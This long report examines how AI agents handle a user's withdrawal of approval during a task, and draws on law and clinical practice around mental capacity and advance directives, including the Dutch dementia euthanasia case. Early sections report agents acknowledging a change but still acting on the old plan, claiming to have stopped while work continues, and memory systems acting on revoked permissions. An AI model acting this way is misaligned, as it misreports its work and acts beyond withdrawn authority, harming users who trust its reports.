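Revisions tested whether the agent took the message in, because most models scored close to zero without it. Opus's score passed 50 per cent after about 15 actions. Retractions tested this less well, because agents did fairly well even without the message. The retraction scores are therefore weak evidence that agents heed even a small withdrawal.

When Zou and colleagues split the missing information across several messages, success generally rose with each one. Opus, for example, went from 5 per cent with no messages to 42 per cent with three. Each message supplied something the agent needed, so these results do not show that interruptions are harmless. DeepSeek's score fell by one task out of 165 at the third message. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop is too small to support that.

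An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent could acknowledge the message, but it left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. An assistant told to stop can fail in a similar way, replying "I've stopped" while a form it filled in earlier is still being processed.

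Voice agents have the same difficulty, with less time to respond. *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 voice-model configurations on six kinds of interruption, again none of them an order to stop. OpenAI's audio models correctly carried on after an "mm-hm" less than a third of the time.

### Why an acknowledged cancellation proves little

An agent that understands "stop" may still be unable to end what it has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The controlling program requests cancellation and receives a success response. It revokes the token, the digital key the task used to log in, and the local program exits. All of these signals are accurate, but a remote worker process can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into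 a completed transaction.

A success response to a cancellation request shows only that some program accepted the request. MCP and A2A, two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation as an attempt and don't guarantee that the underlying work has ended. Revoking a token leaves in place other keys that the task derived from it and jobs that a provider has already accepted. When one program exits, the programs it started elsewhere may still be running. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) agrees with *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* on this point, stating that revoking an agent's permission blocks a retry but doesn't establish whether the service completed the original request.

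Asking each provider whether it has any work left isn't enough to confirm that the task has stopped. One provider can truthfully report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the recipient can report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Shutting down every program that touched the task would go too far, because some of those programs may also be doing jobs for other people.

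Zhu and Wang propose revoking the task's authority at one recorded moment and having every provider block later work that relies on it. Work with separate approval can continue. The system then accounts for each message in transit and reports that the authority has ended, that it hasn't, or that it is impossible to tell. A timeout never counts as success, and a provider that offers no way to check can't contribute to a finding that the authority has ended. That finding also doesn't undo anything that went through before the blocks were in place.

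A test of the design covered 17 scenarios and involved no real providers. Cancellation alone let a late action through in two runs, and retiring the authority without barriers let one through in another. With the authority retired and barriers in place, the system refused the late action in two runs, as well as after a restart and when an outdated program tried again. This was a small test of the logic, and real banks and shops would have to agree to build the barriers.

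An assistant can adopt the three-way verdict without waiting for them. If the payment agent has confirmed the cancellation but the bank hasn't, the assistant should tell the woman that it has asked to cancel the wire but doesn't yet know whether the money will leave. This is less comforting than "done", but it gives her a reason to phone the bank while there may still be time.

A similar problem exists on the servers that run the model. When a user changes the plan, the server usually aborts the old request and starts a new one. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Serving a Revisable World* that in 18 such trials, 170 tokens (fragments of text) from the abandoned requests still reached the programs receiving the output. That hardly matters in a chat window, but it could if the receiving program acts on those tokens.

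RETIRE, a system developed at NVIDIA, gives each attempt at a task a version number. When the plan changes, the server first raises the number and blocks any further output that carries the old one. It then stops the old work at a safe point and passes anything still useful to the new attempt, such as documents the model has already processed. A pause keeps the same version number, and no new attempt follows a final cancellation.

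RETIRE cut the wait for the new version's first output by a median of 17 per cent compared with aborting and starting from scratch. Doctors can sometimes reasonably argue for finishing a procedure because stopping would waste what the patient has already been through. That argument is weaker for a software agent if its useful work can be preserved. But versioned execution controls only the model's output and stored state on the server, so it can't recall a payment that has already been sent.

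### Permissions that persist in memory

Agents that work for the same person over weeks also store permissions in memory, and may still act on a permission after it is withdrawn. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports tests of five major memory systems in which someone had marked a stored policy as revoked. None enforced the revocation in every case. Ordinary searches returned revoked policies, and agents acted on them even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Changing a single search setting switched one system between safe and unsafe behaviour. Looking the policy up again in the same memory was not an independent check. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent saw them stopped unsafe actions, including some in a system that does not mark entries as revoked.

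There is little research on agents whose approval is withdrawn during a task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action, and 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that stored information had affected. None reported how well such a recovery worked or what resources it required. The survey describes the revocation of partly delegated permissions as "largely unaddressed". These counts of research works don't show how many products let a user revoke a permission. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on permissions and rollback, so they are less likely to have missed it.

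They also ran a pilot with seven set-ups and nine scenarios, scoring each on 15 duties such as recording a deletion or blocking an action whose permission had lapsed. Three set-ups that stored events as plain text met only 7 of the 15, and none could report the current state of a permission after someone revoked it. A simple rule-based program with a dedicated record for permissions met all 15. The plain-text set-ups had the relevant information but no record of which permissions were current. The models in the pilot were small, and a much stronger one might infer this from the text. Even so, it seems unwise to rely on a model to infer that a user has withdrawn permission when a database field could record it.

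### What depends on the model and what on the software

The software can enforce only a withdrawal that someone has recorded. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the withdrawal was already in a service's records, so no model had to interpret "wait, not that one". When a user types such a message, the model has to recognise it as a possible withdrawal. For the clearest cases, developers can provide a stop button that cancels the approval without going through the model. When a message is ambiguous, pausing has to include suspending the approval, because a wire transfer can go out while the assistant is writing its question.

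Other parts of honouring a withdrawal depend on how the model behaves. It has to keep the irreversible step separate from the preparation, so that the user has a chance to intervene. It also has to accept a refusal and report which parts of the task it could not confirm had stopped.

A model cannot respond to a change made after it has sent its final request. Santos-Grueiro showed this with LangChain in 23 runs where the owner changed something after the model had asked to write to a record but before the software carried out the request, and the model had no turn in between. The unmodified software made all 28 of the resulting writes without authority, while the version with the added check refused every one. Responsibility for preventing such writes therefore lies with the companies that build the agent's software and the services it uses.

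If the user later says "carry on", the software needs a new approval, as in the medical rule. The old approval should stay cancelled so that it can't be applied to a price or recipient that has changed since the user gave it.

A check at the commit point can establish that the woman's approval is still active and covers this exact wire transfer, but not that she understood what she was approving. Her approval would also remain active if she lost the capacity to decide an hour after giving it.

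## Judging decision-making capacity: clinical practice and language models

A bank can check whether the woman's approval is still active, but it has no record of whether she understood the payment. Someone has to judge that from what she says and does. Doctors routinely make such judgments about patients, and researchers have measured how often doctors agree and how often they miss incapacity. An AI assistant would be attempting the same judgment with far less information.

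### The legal test and the four abilities

Under section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain makes them unable to make a particular decision at the time it needs making. Section 3 treats someone as unable to decide if they fail at even one of four things: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating a decision. Whoever claims that the person lacks capacity has to prove it on the balance of probabilities.

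In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court told judges to ask first whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment is the reason they can't. An assessor who starts from the diagnosis may read every odd answer as a symptom. It must also be clear that the impairment causes the inability. Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations* describes a later case in which the Court of Appeal allowed an appeal because the lower court had looked only for a "connection" between the person's mental disturbances and their difficulty in weighing information.

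This matters when someone has been tricked. If a fraudster has convinced the woman that her landlord has changed banks, she misunderstands the payment because of a lie, and she may have no impairment. She needs to be told the truth, and she should still make the decision herself.

The four requirements are less demanding than they sound. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005), a person needs to retain the information only long enough to decide, and someone who can blink to answer yes or no can communicate. An assessor can't conclude that a person doesn't understand until someone has explained the matter in a way that suits that person. The Supreme Court added that judges shouldn't expect the person to analyse the decision more finely than people with full capacity usually do.

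The relevant information includes foreseeable consequences for other people. JB was an autistic man who wanted sexual relationships but could not accept that a partner could withdraw her consent partway through sex. The court held that he had to be able to understand this to have capacity to decide.

In the United States, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso drew up a similar list from legal cases and academic work. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, lists the four abilities as communicating a choice, understanding the information, appreciating the situation and its consequences, and reasoning about the options. Appreciation means seeing that the information applies to oneself. A patient may explain what gangrene does to a foot and still deny that anything is wrong with his own.

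The drafters of the English Act left out the word "appreciation" because they expected it to cause complications, but judges use the idea anyway. In *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021) analysed 131 judgments and found that appreciation was the most common reason for a finding about capacity, appearing in 41 per cent of the relevant passages. Judges and expert witnesses sometimes treated it as part of understanding and sometimes as part of using or weighing information. In 42 per cent of passages, they didn't connect their reasoning to any of the Act's criteria. The English and American tests are therefore more similar in court than in their wording.

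### A patient who refused amputation

*Re C*, a High Court case decided in October 1993 and reported in 1994, shows how much a judgment of capacity can depend on appreciation. According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a legal commentary on the case, C was 68 and had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, with chronic paranoid schizophrenia. Doctors found gangrene in his foot. A vascular surgeon expected him to die very soon unless his leg was amputated below the knee, and put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15 per cent at most.

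C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital would not promise never to amputate, so he asked the court for an injunction.

Mr Justice Thorpe granted it. The Independent's *Law Report* (1993) lists the three stages he divided the decision into: understanding and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. Parliament passed the Mental Capacity Act twelve years later, so the table applies both tests to C in hindsight.

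| Mental Capacity Act 2005 | Appelbaum and Grisso | C's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the information | Understand | He took in what the doctors told him |
| Retain it | No separate ability | He remembered it |
| No separate criterion | Appreciate that it applies to oneself | Disputed: an outside expert thought he did not really believe it, but the judge found that he did "in his own way" |
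| Use or weigh it | Reason about the options | Disputed: the expert thought he could not evaluate it, but the judge found that he had reached a clear choice |
| Communicate the decision | Communicate a choice | He refused clearly and repeatedly |
| An impairment causes the inability | No separate requirement | He had persecutory delusions, but there was no evidence that he blamed his doctors for the gangrene |

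C's own psychiatrist was sure that he lacked capacity. Thorpe rejected her evidence, partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her assessment of C's capacity.

The outside expert, a forensic psychiatrist, thought the illness had reduced C's capacity, but not enough to override him. He couldn't tell whether C's disbelief that he might die came from schizophrenia, ordinary conviction, or both. This evidence is hard to reconcile with either test. A patient who could not evaluate the information would be unable to "use or weigh" it, and would fail at reasoning too. The expert reached his conclusion by balancing C's autonomy against the preservation of life, which is not part of either test.

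Thorpe's finding looks sounder as a judgment about C himself, who gave evidence. C was willing to follow medical advice on everything except amputation. His surgeon had known many patients to refuse amputation and saw nothing unusual in C's state of mind. The operation also carried a 15 per cent risk of death, so refusing it was less strange than it first appeared.

Courts have found that other patients who opposed amputation lacked capacity. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge began from the principle that a capable adult's refusal "does not have to be justified to anyone". But according to a summary from University Hospital Southampton, he found that Mr B had only a limited understanding of the information about his foot and could not weigh it. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026)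 reports on LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and diabetes who had gangrene in her fingers and toes and wanted to delay surgery. The court authorised the operation, which it can do only for someone who lacks capacity. C and LE both had schizophrenia and both opposed amputation, so neither fact could have settled whether they had capacity.

### How an assessment is done

Appelbaum works through a case much like C's. A 75-year-old woman with diabetes refuses to have her gangrenous foot amputated. She feels she has lived long enough and doesn't want to lose part of her leg before she dies. Her doctor has known her for 15 years and thinks she has become more confused over the past year, and perhaps depressed.

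The assessor first makes sure that the patient has the relevant facts, if necessary by having her doctor explain them again in the assessor's presence, because a poor answer might otherwise only show that nobody told her. The assessor then asks her to describe in her own words what is wrong with her foot, what the doctors propose and what the alternatives are. To test appreciation, the assessor asks what she believes will happen if she has no treatment and why she thinks her doctor recommended it. To test reasoning, the assessor asks why her choice is better than the other one, though her reasons don't have to persuade anyone.

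Appelbaum notes that frequent reversals of choice may indicate a lack of capacity when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. The woman who told her assistant to stop and then to carry on reversed her choice only once, and many people hesitate before a large payment. Kane and colleagues found that only 2 per cent of the passages they studied concerned whether a person could hold a stable preference.

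If the patient does badly, the assessor looks for reversible causes. Fever, low oxygen and sedation can temporarily impair thinking. If she is too frightened to take in what she hears, a person she trusts can join the conversation. Appelbaum advises assessors to test a patient on at least two occasions, if possible, before concluding that she lacks capacity.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* argues that language models could help at this stage by explaining a treatment in the patient's preferred language, adjusting the explanation to her questions and remaining available at any hour. An assistant can offer this help without first deciding whether she can understand the treatment or needs help to do so.

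For difficult cases, assessors can use a structured interview. The most widely used is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), which takes about 15 to 20 minutes. The interviewer tells the patient about her condition and the recommended treatment, asks about each of the four abilities, and scores her answers as adequate (2 points), partly sufficient (1) or insufficient (0). According to *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, the maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

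The MacCAT-T has no total score, and *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that its manual gives no definite threshold for passing, though researchers have proposed some. The choice of threshold can change how many people fail. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compared two ways of setting thresholds for the same 37 people, who were deciding whether to take part in research. Thirty-one failed on at least one ability when the thresholds were based on healthy people's scores, and 23 did when they were based on expert judgment.

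Simpler tests have the same problem. The Mini-Mental State Examination gives up to 30 points for things like memory and knowing the date. Someone who gets the year wrong, as the woman did, loses one point. Appelbaum reports that people who score below 19 are very likely to lack capacity and that scores somewhere above 23 to 26 strongly suggest that they have it, but no single cut-off separates the two groups well.

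### Whether higher stakes should raise the bar

Appelbaum thinks that how much understanding is enough should depend on what the person stands to lose. He would expect a relatively high level of performance from the woman refusing amputation, because she will probably die without the surgery. He reasons that any threshold balances respecting people's choices against protecting them from bad ones, and that protection matters more when the potential harm is greater. A US presidential commission on medical ethics endorsed this "sliding scale", and many experts believe that courts already use it.

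English judges have reasoned along these lines. In *Re T* (1992), which *The Right to Choose* also discusses, a woman had refused a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, and perhaps without knowing that she might need one to survive. Lord Donaldson held that doctors must ask whether a patient's capacity has fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance. The Mental Capacity Act's code of practice takes the milder position that it is more important for a person to understand the relevant information when the possible consequences are more serious.

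Doctors usually recommend what they think is safest, so a threshold that rises with risk is nearly always higher for patients who refuse. Suppose two patients have the same disease and understand it equally poorly. The one who accepts surgery is judged to have capacity, while the one who declines is not, because the threshold for refusing is higher. The assessor may believe she is testing their abilities, but only the patient who disagreed with her has lost the right to decide. The law forbids assessors to infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice, yet a sliding threshold still lets the choice affect their judgment. C's psychiatrist may have done something like this without noticing.

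The sliding scale also does not reliably protect people when the stakes are highest. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* examined nine Dutch cases in which doctors had used the Appelbaum criteria. The doctors did not appear to set a high bar for capacity, even though the patients were asking to die. One doctor stated that a patient lacked some of the four abilities but still considered her competent.

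An assessor can meet much of the objection by looking more carefully when the stakes are higher, without requiring better answers. An assistant might ask nothing before a £20 payment and several questions before a transfer of someone's life savings, but judge the answers by the same standard. It should also ask those questions when the user is about to take an equally risky step that the assistant suggested. A patient who accepts surgery with a 15 per cent risk of death needs to understand that risk as much as one who refuses. However, a longer interview gives a tired or nervous person more chances to make mistakes.

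### How often assessors agree, and what they miss

Doctors who assess the same person's capacity often disagree. Marson (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*, asked five physicians experienced in assessing people with dementia to watch videotaped interviews with 45 older adults and judge whether each could consent to treatment. Of these adults, 29 had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 were healthy. Appelbaum gives the physicians' agreement as a kappa of 0.14 and describes it as no better than chance.

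Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). Suppose two doctors assess the same patients and each finds half of them capable. They would agree half the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 would mean they agreed about 57 per cent of the time.

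Some of this disagreement arises because doctors apply different standards. Marson (2000), in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, gave physicians specific legal standards to use, and Appelbaum reports that kappa rose to 0.46. In the same imaginary example, that would mean agreement on 73 per cent of patients. Other clinicians assessed 40 patients with a mean kappa of 0.76. The patients they disagreed about had abilities between those of the patients they agreed had capacity and those they agreed lacked it. This suggests that assessors can agree about clear cases and that borderline cases are hard for everybody.

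Courts see many borderline cases. In an earlier study of 40 disputes about capacity in the Court of Protection, Kane and colleagues found that the experts or other professionals disagreed with one another in 15, and that the judge disagreed with all the experts in 4 more. Some critics would abandon the concept of mental capacity, but Kane and colleagues argue that no one has yet offered a replacement that does everything it does.

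Those assessors knew that capacity was in question, but staff on ordinary hospital wards often don't consider it. Laura Sessums and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of patients without severe mental illness in *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011). According to Physician's Weekly, 2.8 per cent of healthy older adults lacked capacity, while *Decisions, decisions* (2019), in Today's Hospitalist, puts the figure for medical inpatients at 26 per cent. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 inpatients with acute conditions that put it as high as 48 per cent. The teams treating those patients had noticed only about a quarter of the people who lacked capacity.

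*Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* reports that, across eight studies, physicians identified 42 per cent of the patients whom a formal evaluation found to lack capacity. It isn't clear whether they failed to recognise the others or were reluctant to say so. Today's Hospitalist suggests that doctors usually think about capacity only when a patient has something like delirium or severe dementia, and don't examine patients who are pleasant and cooperative. An assistant that asked questions only when a user objected or behaved oddly would probably miss confused users who politely agree to everything, and they may be in more danger than confused users who argue.

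### Three language models and a Turkish medical board

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with specialists on 234 real cases of adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital between 2018 and 2024. For each person, a board made up of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a specialist in forensic medicine had recommended full guardianship, a more limited measure or no guardianship.

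Two forensic specialists turned each file into an anonymous summary, or vignette, without seeing the board's conclusion. They left out phrases that would give away the answer, such as a statement that the person could not manage their affairs. Each model received each vignette with the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code and had to choose one outcome. The table shows how many of the board's recommendations each model matched.

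| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship for mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request (Article 408) | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A legal adviser for certain transactions (Article 429) | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| Guardianship for addiction or squandering money (Article 406) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
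| Overall agreement | 234 | 82.5% | 86.3% | 79.5% |
| Kappa | | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The overall percentages overstate the models' performance, because a model that answered "full guardianship" every time would have matched the board in 66 per cent of cases. The kappas, which account for this, still show reasonable agreement. The differences between the three models were not statistically significant.

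The models did well when the board had recommended full guardianship or no guardianship, and badly when it had recommended something in between. When they got an Article 408 case wrong, they most often chose full guardianship. That error would impose the heaviest restriction on someone whose legal measure depends on their own request.

The vignettes for these cases left out an important fact, whether the person had asked for a guardian, because the court files didn't consistently record it. Aydogan and colleagues attribute the models' errors partly to this omission and partly to the models' tendency to give more weight to diagnoses and disabilities than to remaining abilities. The study can't separate the two causes, but the poor results for legal advisers, at least from ChatGPT and Claude, suggest that the omission doesn't fully explain the errors.

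Across the three models, 59 of the 81 answers to Article 408 cases were wrong. Yet specialists who checked all 702 of the models' answers for unjustified or needlessly restrictive recommendations flagged only 4. A fluent written argument for guardianship can evidently look sound to an expert even when the board had recommended something milder.

When Aydogan and colleagues repeated the test a month later, each model gave the same answer in 94 to 97 per cent of cases. That is more consistent than many doctors are with one another, but it also means that the models repeated most of their mistakes. Two specialists reviewed 60 cases with and without the models' help. They revised their initial recommendation in 13.3 per cent of unaided reviews and 6.7 per cent of aided ones. This might mean that the models made them more consistent, or that seeing a model's confident answer discouraged them from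 reconsidering.

The models leaned towards restriction, whereas doctors on hospital wards tend to overlook incapacity. These findings are compatible because a court had already doubted the capacity of everyone in the Turkish study, and the board recommended some restriction for 85 per cent of them. Few groups of AI assistant users would resemble the people in that study. The three models date from late 2025, and newer ones may handle the intermediate cases better, though they would still lack any fact that the vignette left out.

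### What the vignettes leave out

Specialists had done most of the assessment before a model received a Turkish case. The sample prompt describes a 72-year-old woman with a five-year history of Alzheimer's disease who scored 17 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination and had trouble following the interview. A psychiatrist had found her insight and judgment impaired. The model had to match these findings to a legal category. An assistant talking to her would have to detect the difficulties itself, perhaps while she was trying to hide them.

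The board was also answering a broader question than the one an assistant faces. Guardianship depends on whether someone can manage their affairs in general, while the English test covers one decision at one time. Someone who needs a guardian under Turkish law might still be able to decide whether to give a niece £50.

A vignette also gives no chance to ask follow-up questions. An assessor who gets a confused reply can rephrase the question, fetch a hearing aid or return after lunch, and the person may do much better. A live assistant has an advantage over the models in the study because it could have asked the people in the Article 408 cases whether they wanted a guardian.

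But talking to someone can mislead an assessor too. Community Care Inform, a resource for social workers, notes that a person may understand, retain and communicate information and still be unable to use or weigh it. This can happen when an impairment affects their ability to plan and control their actions. Kane and colleagues note that some people's impulsiveness shows only in the real situation. A man with a frontal lobe injury might explain the dangers of online gambling well to his AI assistant and still place a bet as soon as the site opens. The assistant would have no reason for concern from his answers alone, but it might if it could see his betting history.

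Aydogan and colleagues did not test whether rewording a vignette would change a model's answer. This is a serious gap because every user words things differently in conversation. Research on dementia hasn't filled it. Mehta, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies in *Large Language Models in Dementia Assessment and Management* and found good experimental results for detecting the disease but little testing in real clinics. Only 10 of the studies reported any check for bias. Even perfect detection of dementia would not show whether a person with mild dementia had the capacity to decide on a particular payment.

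### What an assistant may infer from text

An assistant can use the four abilities to decide what to ask. Before sending the woman's money, it could test her understanding by asking who the recipient is and what the payment is for. It could ask what she would do if he turned out to be someone other than she thinks, to see whether she appreciates that this could happen to her. It could also ask what changed her mind between "stop" and "carry on". She might resolve the apparent contradiction by explaining that her nephew is her landlord, that he needs the deposit by Friday, and that she stopped because she couldn't find his account number.

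If her answers remain inconsistent, the assistant may conclude that she hasn't shown that she understands this payment. That can justify a short delay and another explanation, but it is far from enough to find that she lacks capacity. An assessor could make that finding only after also trying all practicable ways of helping her and tracing the problem to an impairment. Clear answers aren't conclusive either, because someone else could be typing them or telling her what to write.

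A diagnosis is weaker evidence of incapacity than people tend to assume. Appelbaum reports that about half of patients in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia have some impairment in at least one of the abilities that capacity requires. For patients admitted with depression, the figure is 20 to 25 per cent. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study that found an impairment in 22 of 92 patients. These people were ill enough to be in hospital, and milder depression may not affect capacity at all. *Ten myths about decision-making capacity* lists as a myth the belief that everyone with certain psychiatric disorders lacks capacity. Severe dementia is an exception, as Appelbaum reports that patients at that stage invariably lack the capacity to decide about treatment. But a user who mentions a diagnosis seldom tells the assistant how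 severe it is or how she is today. If the assistant treated the disclosure as proof of incapacity, people would also learn not to mention their illnesses, even when it would help the assistant to know.

Odd spelling is even weaker evidence, because none of the four abilities involves spelling. A sudden change in how a user writes is more informative. If her sentences abruptly stop making sense, she could be having a stroke, and the assistant should urge her to get emergency help whether or not the payment goes ahead.

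An unwise request mainly shows that the assistant would have chosen differently. In *JB*, the Supreme Court distinguished the English test from an "outcome" approach, under which anyone who rejects the assessor's values or conventional wisdom is by definition incompetent. C's refusal looked close to suicidal when his surgeon gave him a 15 per cent chance of survival, but he survived and kept both feet. Neither outcome could prove whether he had capacity.

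The assistant should say why it is asking. Appelbaum thinks doctors should generally tell patients the purpose of a capacity evaluation, though they don't need explicit consent for it. An assistant could tell the woman that she has described the recipient in two different ways and that it is asking to make sure the money reaches the right person. She could then correct the assistant if it is wrong. If it silently rated her as confused and began restricting what she could do, she would have no chance to explain.

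## Advance instructions that conflict with a person's present wishes

An advance directive is an instruction that a person gives while she has decision-making capacity, to apply after she loses it. She cannot contradict it if she is unconscious when it takes effect, but if she is awake and asks for something else, the people looking after her have two conflicting sets of wishes from the same person.

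Users may put AI assistants in the same position. Suppose a designer with bipolar disorder tells her assistant, while she is well, to refuse any purchase over £500 when she is manic. Four months later, at three in the morning, she asks it to order £6,000 of camera equipment and writes "forget that rule, I've never felt better". Most legal and philosophical arguments about such conflicts come from cases where much more was at stake.

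### The Dutch euthanasia case

Under a Dutch Act in force since 2002, a doctor may end a patient's life at her request if the doctor meets requirements of due care. The request must be voluntary and well considered, and the patient's suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. A doctor may also act on a written directive once the patient can no longer express her will. The same requirements then apply, with the necessary changes ("mutatis mutandis").

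In *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, Buijsen describes the case that forced the courts to decide what those changes were. In April 2016, a geriatrician ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease in a nursing home in The Hague. The woman's mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman was determined to avoid the same fate. Soon after her own diagnosis, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015, she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right" and "at my request".

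She told her general practitioner several times that she would want euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home, but she never asked for it immediately. At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now". She probably lost the capacity to decide about euthanasia during the last year of her life. When she moved into the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive. The geriatrician asked her more than once whether she wanted to die, and she gave answers like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet". Another doctor found her cheerful.

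The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors. Then, with the family's knowledge but not the woman's, she put a sedative in the woman's coffee to keep her from resisting. The woman still drew back when the drip went in. During the lethal injection she woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave her the rest of the dose.

Five bodies ruled on the case.

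| Body | View of the directive | View of her later words and resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | Its two versions conflicted, so the doctor should have been cautious | The doctor should have stopped to reconsider | Due care not met |
| Regional disciplinary board | Ambiguous | A patient with dementia can still refuse, and the doctor should have tried to discuss it with her | Reprimand |
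| Central disciplinary board | Agreed with the regional board | Agreed, but gave the doctor credit for her thorough preparation | Warning |
| District Court of The Hague | Clear enough, given what she had intended | The doctor had no duty to ask a patient who could not decide | Acquittal |
| Supreme Court | Doctors may interpret an unclear directive | Such words do not automatically withdraw a directive | Acquittal upheld, warning quashed |

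The District Court reasoned that if the woman had meant to choose the moment herself, her directive would have been meaningless, because it would only have announced a later request. But someone might well write such a document so that her doctor would take a later request seriously. The woman also made the change herself, apparently while she still had capacity, which makes it the best evidence that she wanted the final say. Buijsen points out that nobody established why she made it.

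The Supreme Court of the Netherlands told doctors to look for anything the patient has said or done that conflicts with her request for euthanasia. But once she can no longer form or express her will, they can't automatically treat her words as withdrawing the request. In its English summary (2020), the court adds that her behaviour may still rule out euthanasia if it shows that she is not in the condition her request describes.

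An objection can be evidence even when it can't revoke a directive. The patient's statement that "it has not gotten that bad yet" could not cancel her directive, but it was relevant to whether she was suffering unbearably. The review committee still accepted that the doctor could reasonably think she was, because a patient need not suffer every minute of the day.

The sedative is harder to defend. The Supreme Court accepted that a doctor may give medication beforehand if the patient might behave irrationally or unpredictably. Sedation can spare the patient a frightening struggle, but it also suppresses the last evidence of what she wants. The review committee thought the doctor should have stopped once the family had to hold the woman down. That view is close to the Canadian rule for a patient who tells her doctors to stop during an angiogram.

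Buijsen mainly objects that the Supreme Court relied on 20-year-old parliamentary papers and ignored human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights requires states that permit euthanasia to protect people who can't choose it freely and with full understanding, but this protection must not make the right to choose worthless in practice.

The Supreme Court's ruling could not affect the doctor. The appeal was meant to clarify the law, according to *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020). The ruling did affect later practice, and *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (DutchNews.nl, 2020) reports that doctors received more permissive guidance in November 2020. Doctors had rarely relied on directives of this kind. According to Buijsen, they reported 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia between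 2012 and 2019, and only 14 rested on a written directive.

### Dworkin and Dresser on the earlier and the present self

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of a person's earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described in a journal. Margo kept losing her place in the mystery novels she read, loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and was one of the happiest people the student had ever known. Dworkin imagined that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness once she had dementia. If she now caught pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

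Dworkin thought that respecting her autonomy required them to let her die. He distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in things like pleasure and comfort, which matter because of how they feel. Critical interests are in what a person believes makes her life good as a whole, such as raising her children well or not ending her life in a state she would have found degrading. He thought autonomy protects people's ability to shape their lives by their own values. Margo has lost that ability, so her present wishes lack the authority of her earlier decision. Her critical interests survive because the way her life ends still affects how well it went, even if she no longer cares. Dworkin accepted that people might find it unforgivable to let a happy woman die, and claimed only that treating her would violate her autonomy.

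The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people see their lives as a story with a fitting end, since many take each day as it comes. People who sign directives may know little about dementia and expect it to be worse than it is. A capable patient who refuses antibiotics can talk to her doctor and change her mind, but Margo can no longer correct her earlier mistake. Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes someone so much that whoever signed the directive was, in effect, deciding for another person. Even if Margo is the same person, Dresser thought her doctors owed more to Margo as she is now, enjoying her life, than to the values she used to hold.

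Dresser has the stronger argument about Margo, who would lose a life she enjoys for the sake of values she can no longer recognise. Dworkin is more convincing about temporary conditions. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood in writing, becomes deranged and begs for a transfusion. If the man will recover and be appalled to learn that he received blood, giving it to him seems wrong. He will have to live with what the doctors did and can tell them whether they were right, which Margo will never be able to do. In this respect, the designer's mania is closer to the Witness's derangement than to Margo's dementia.

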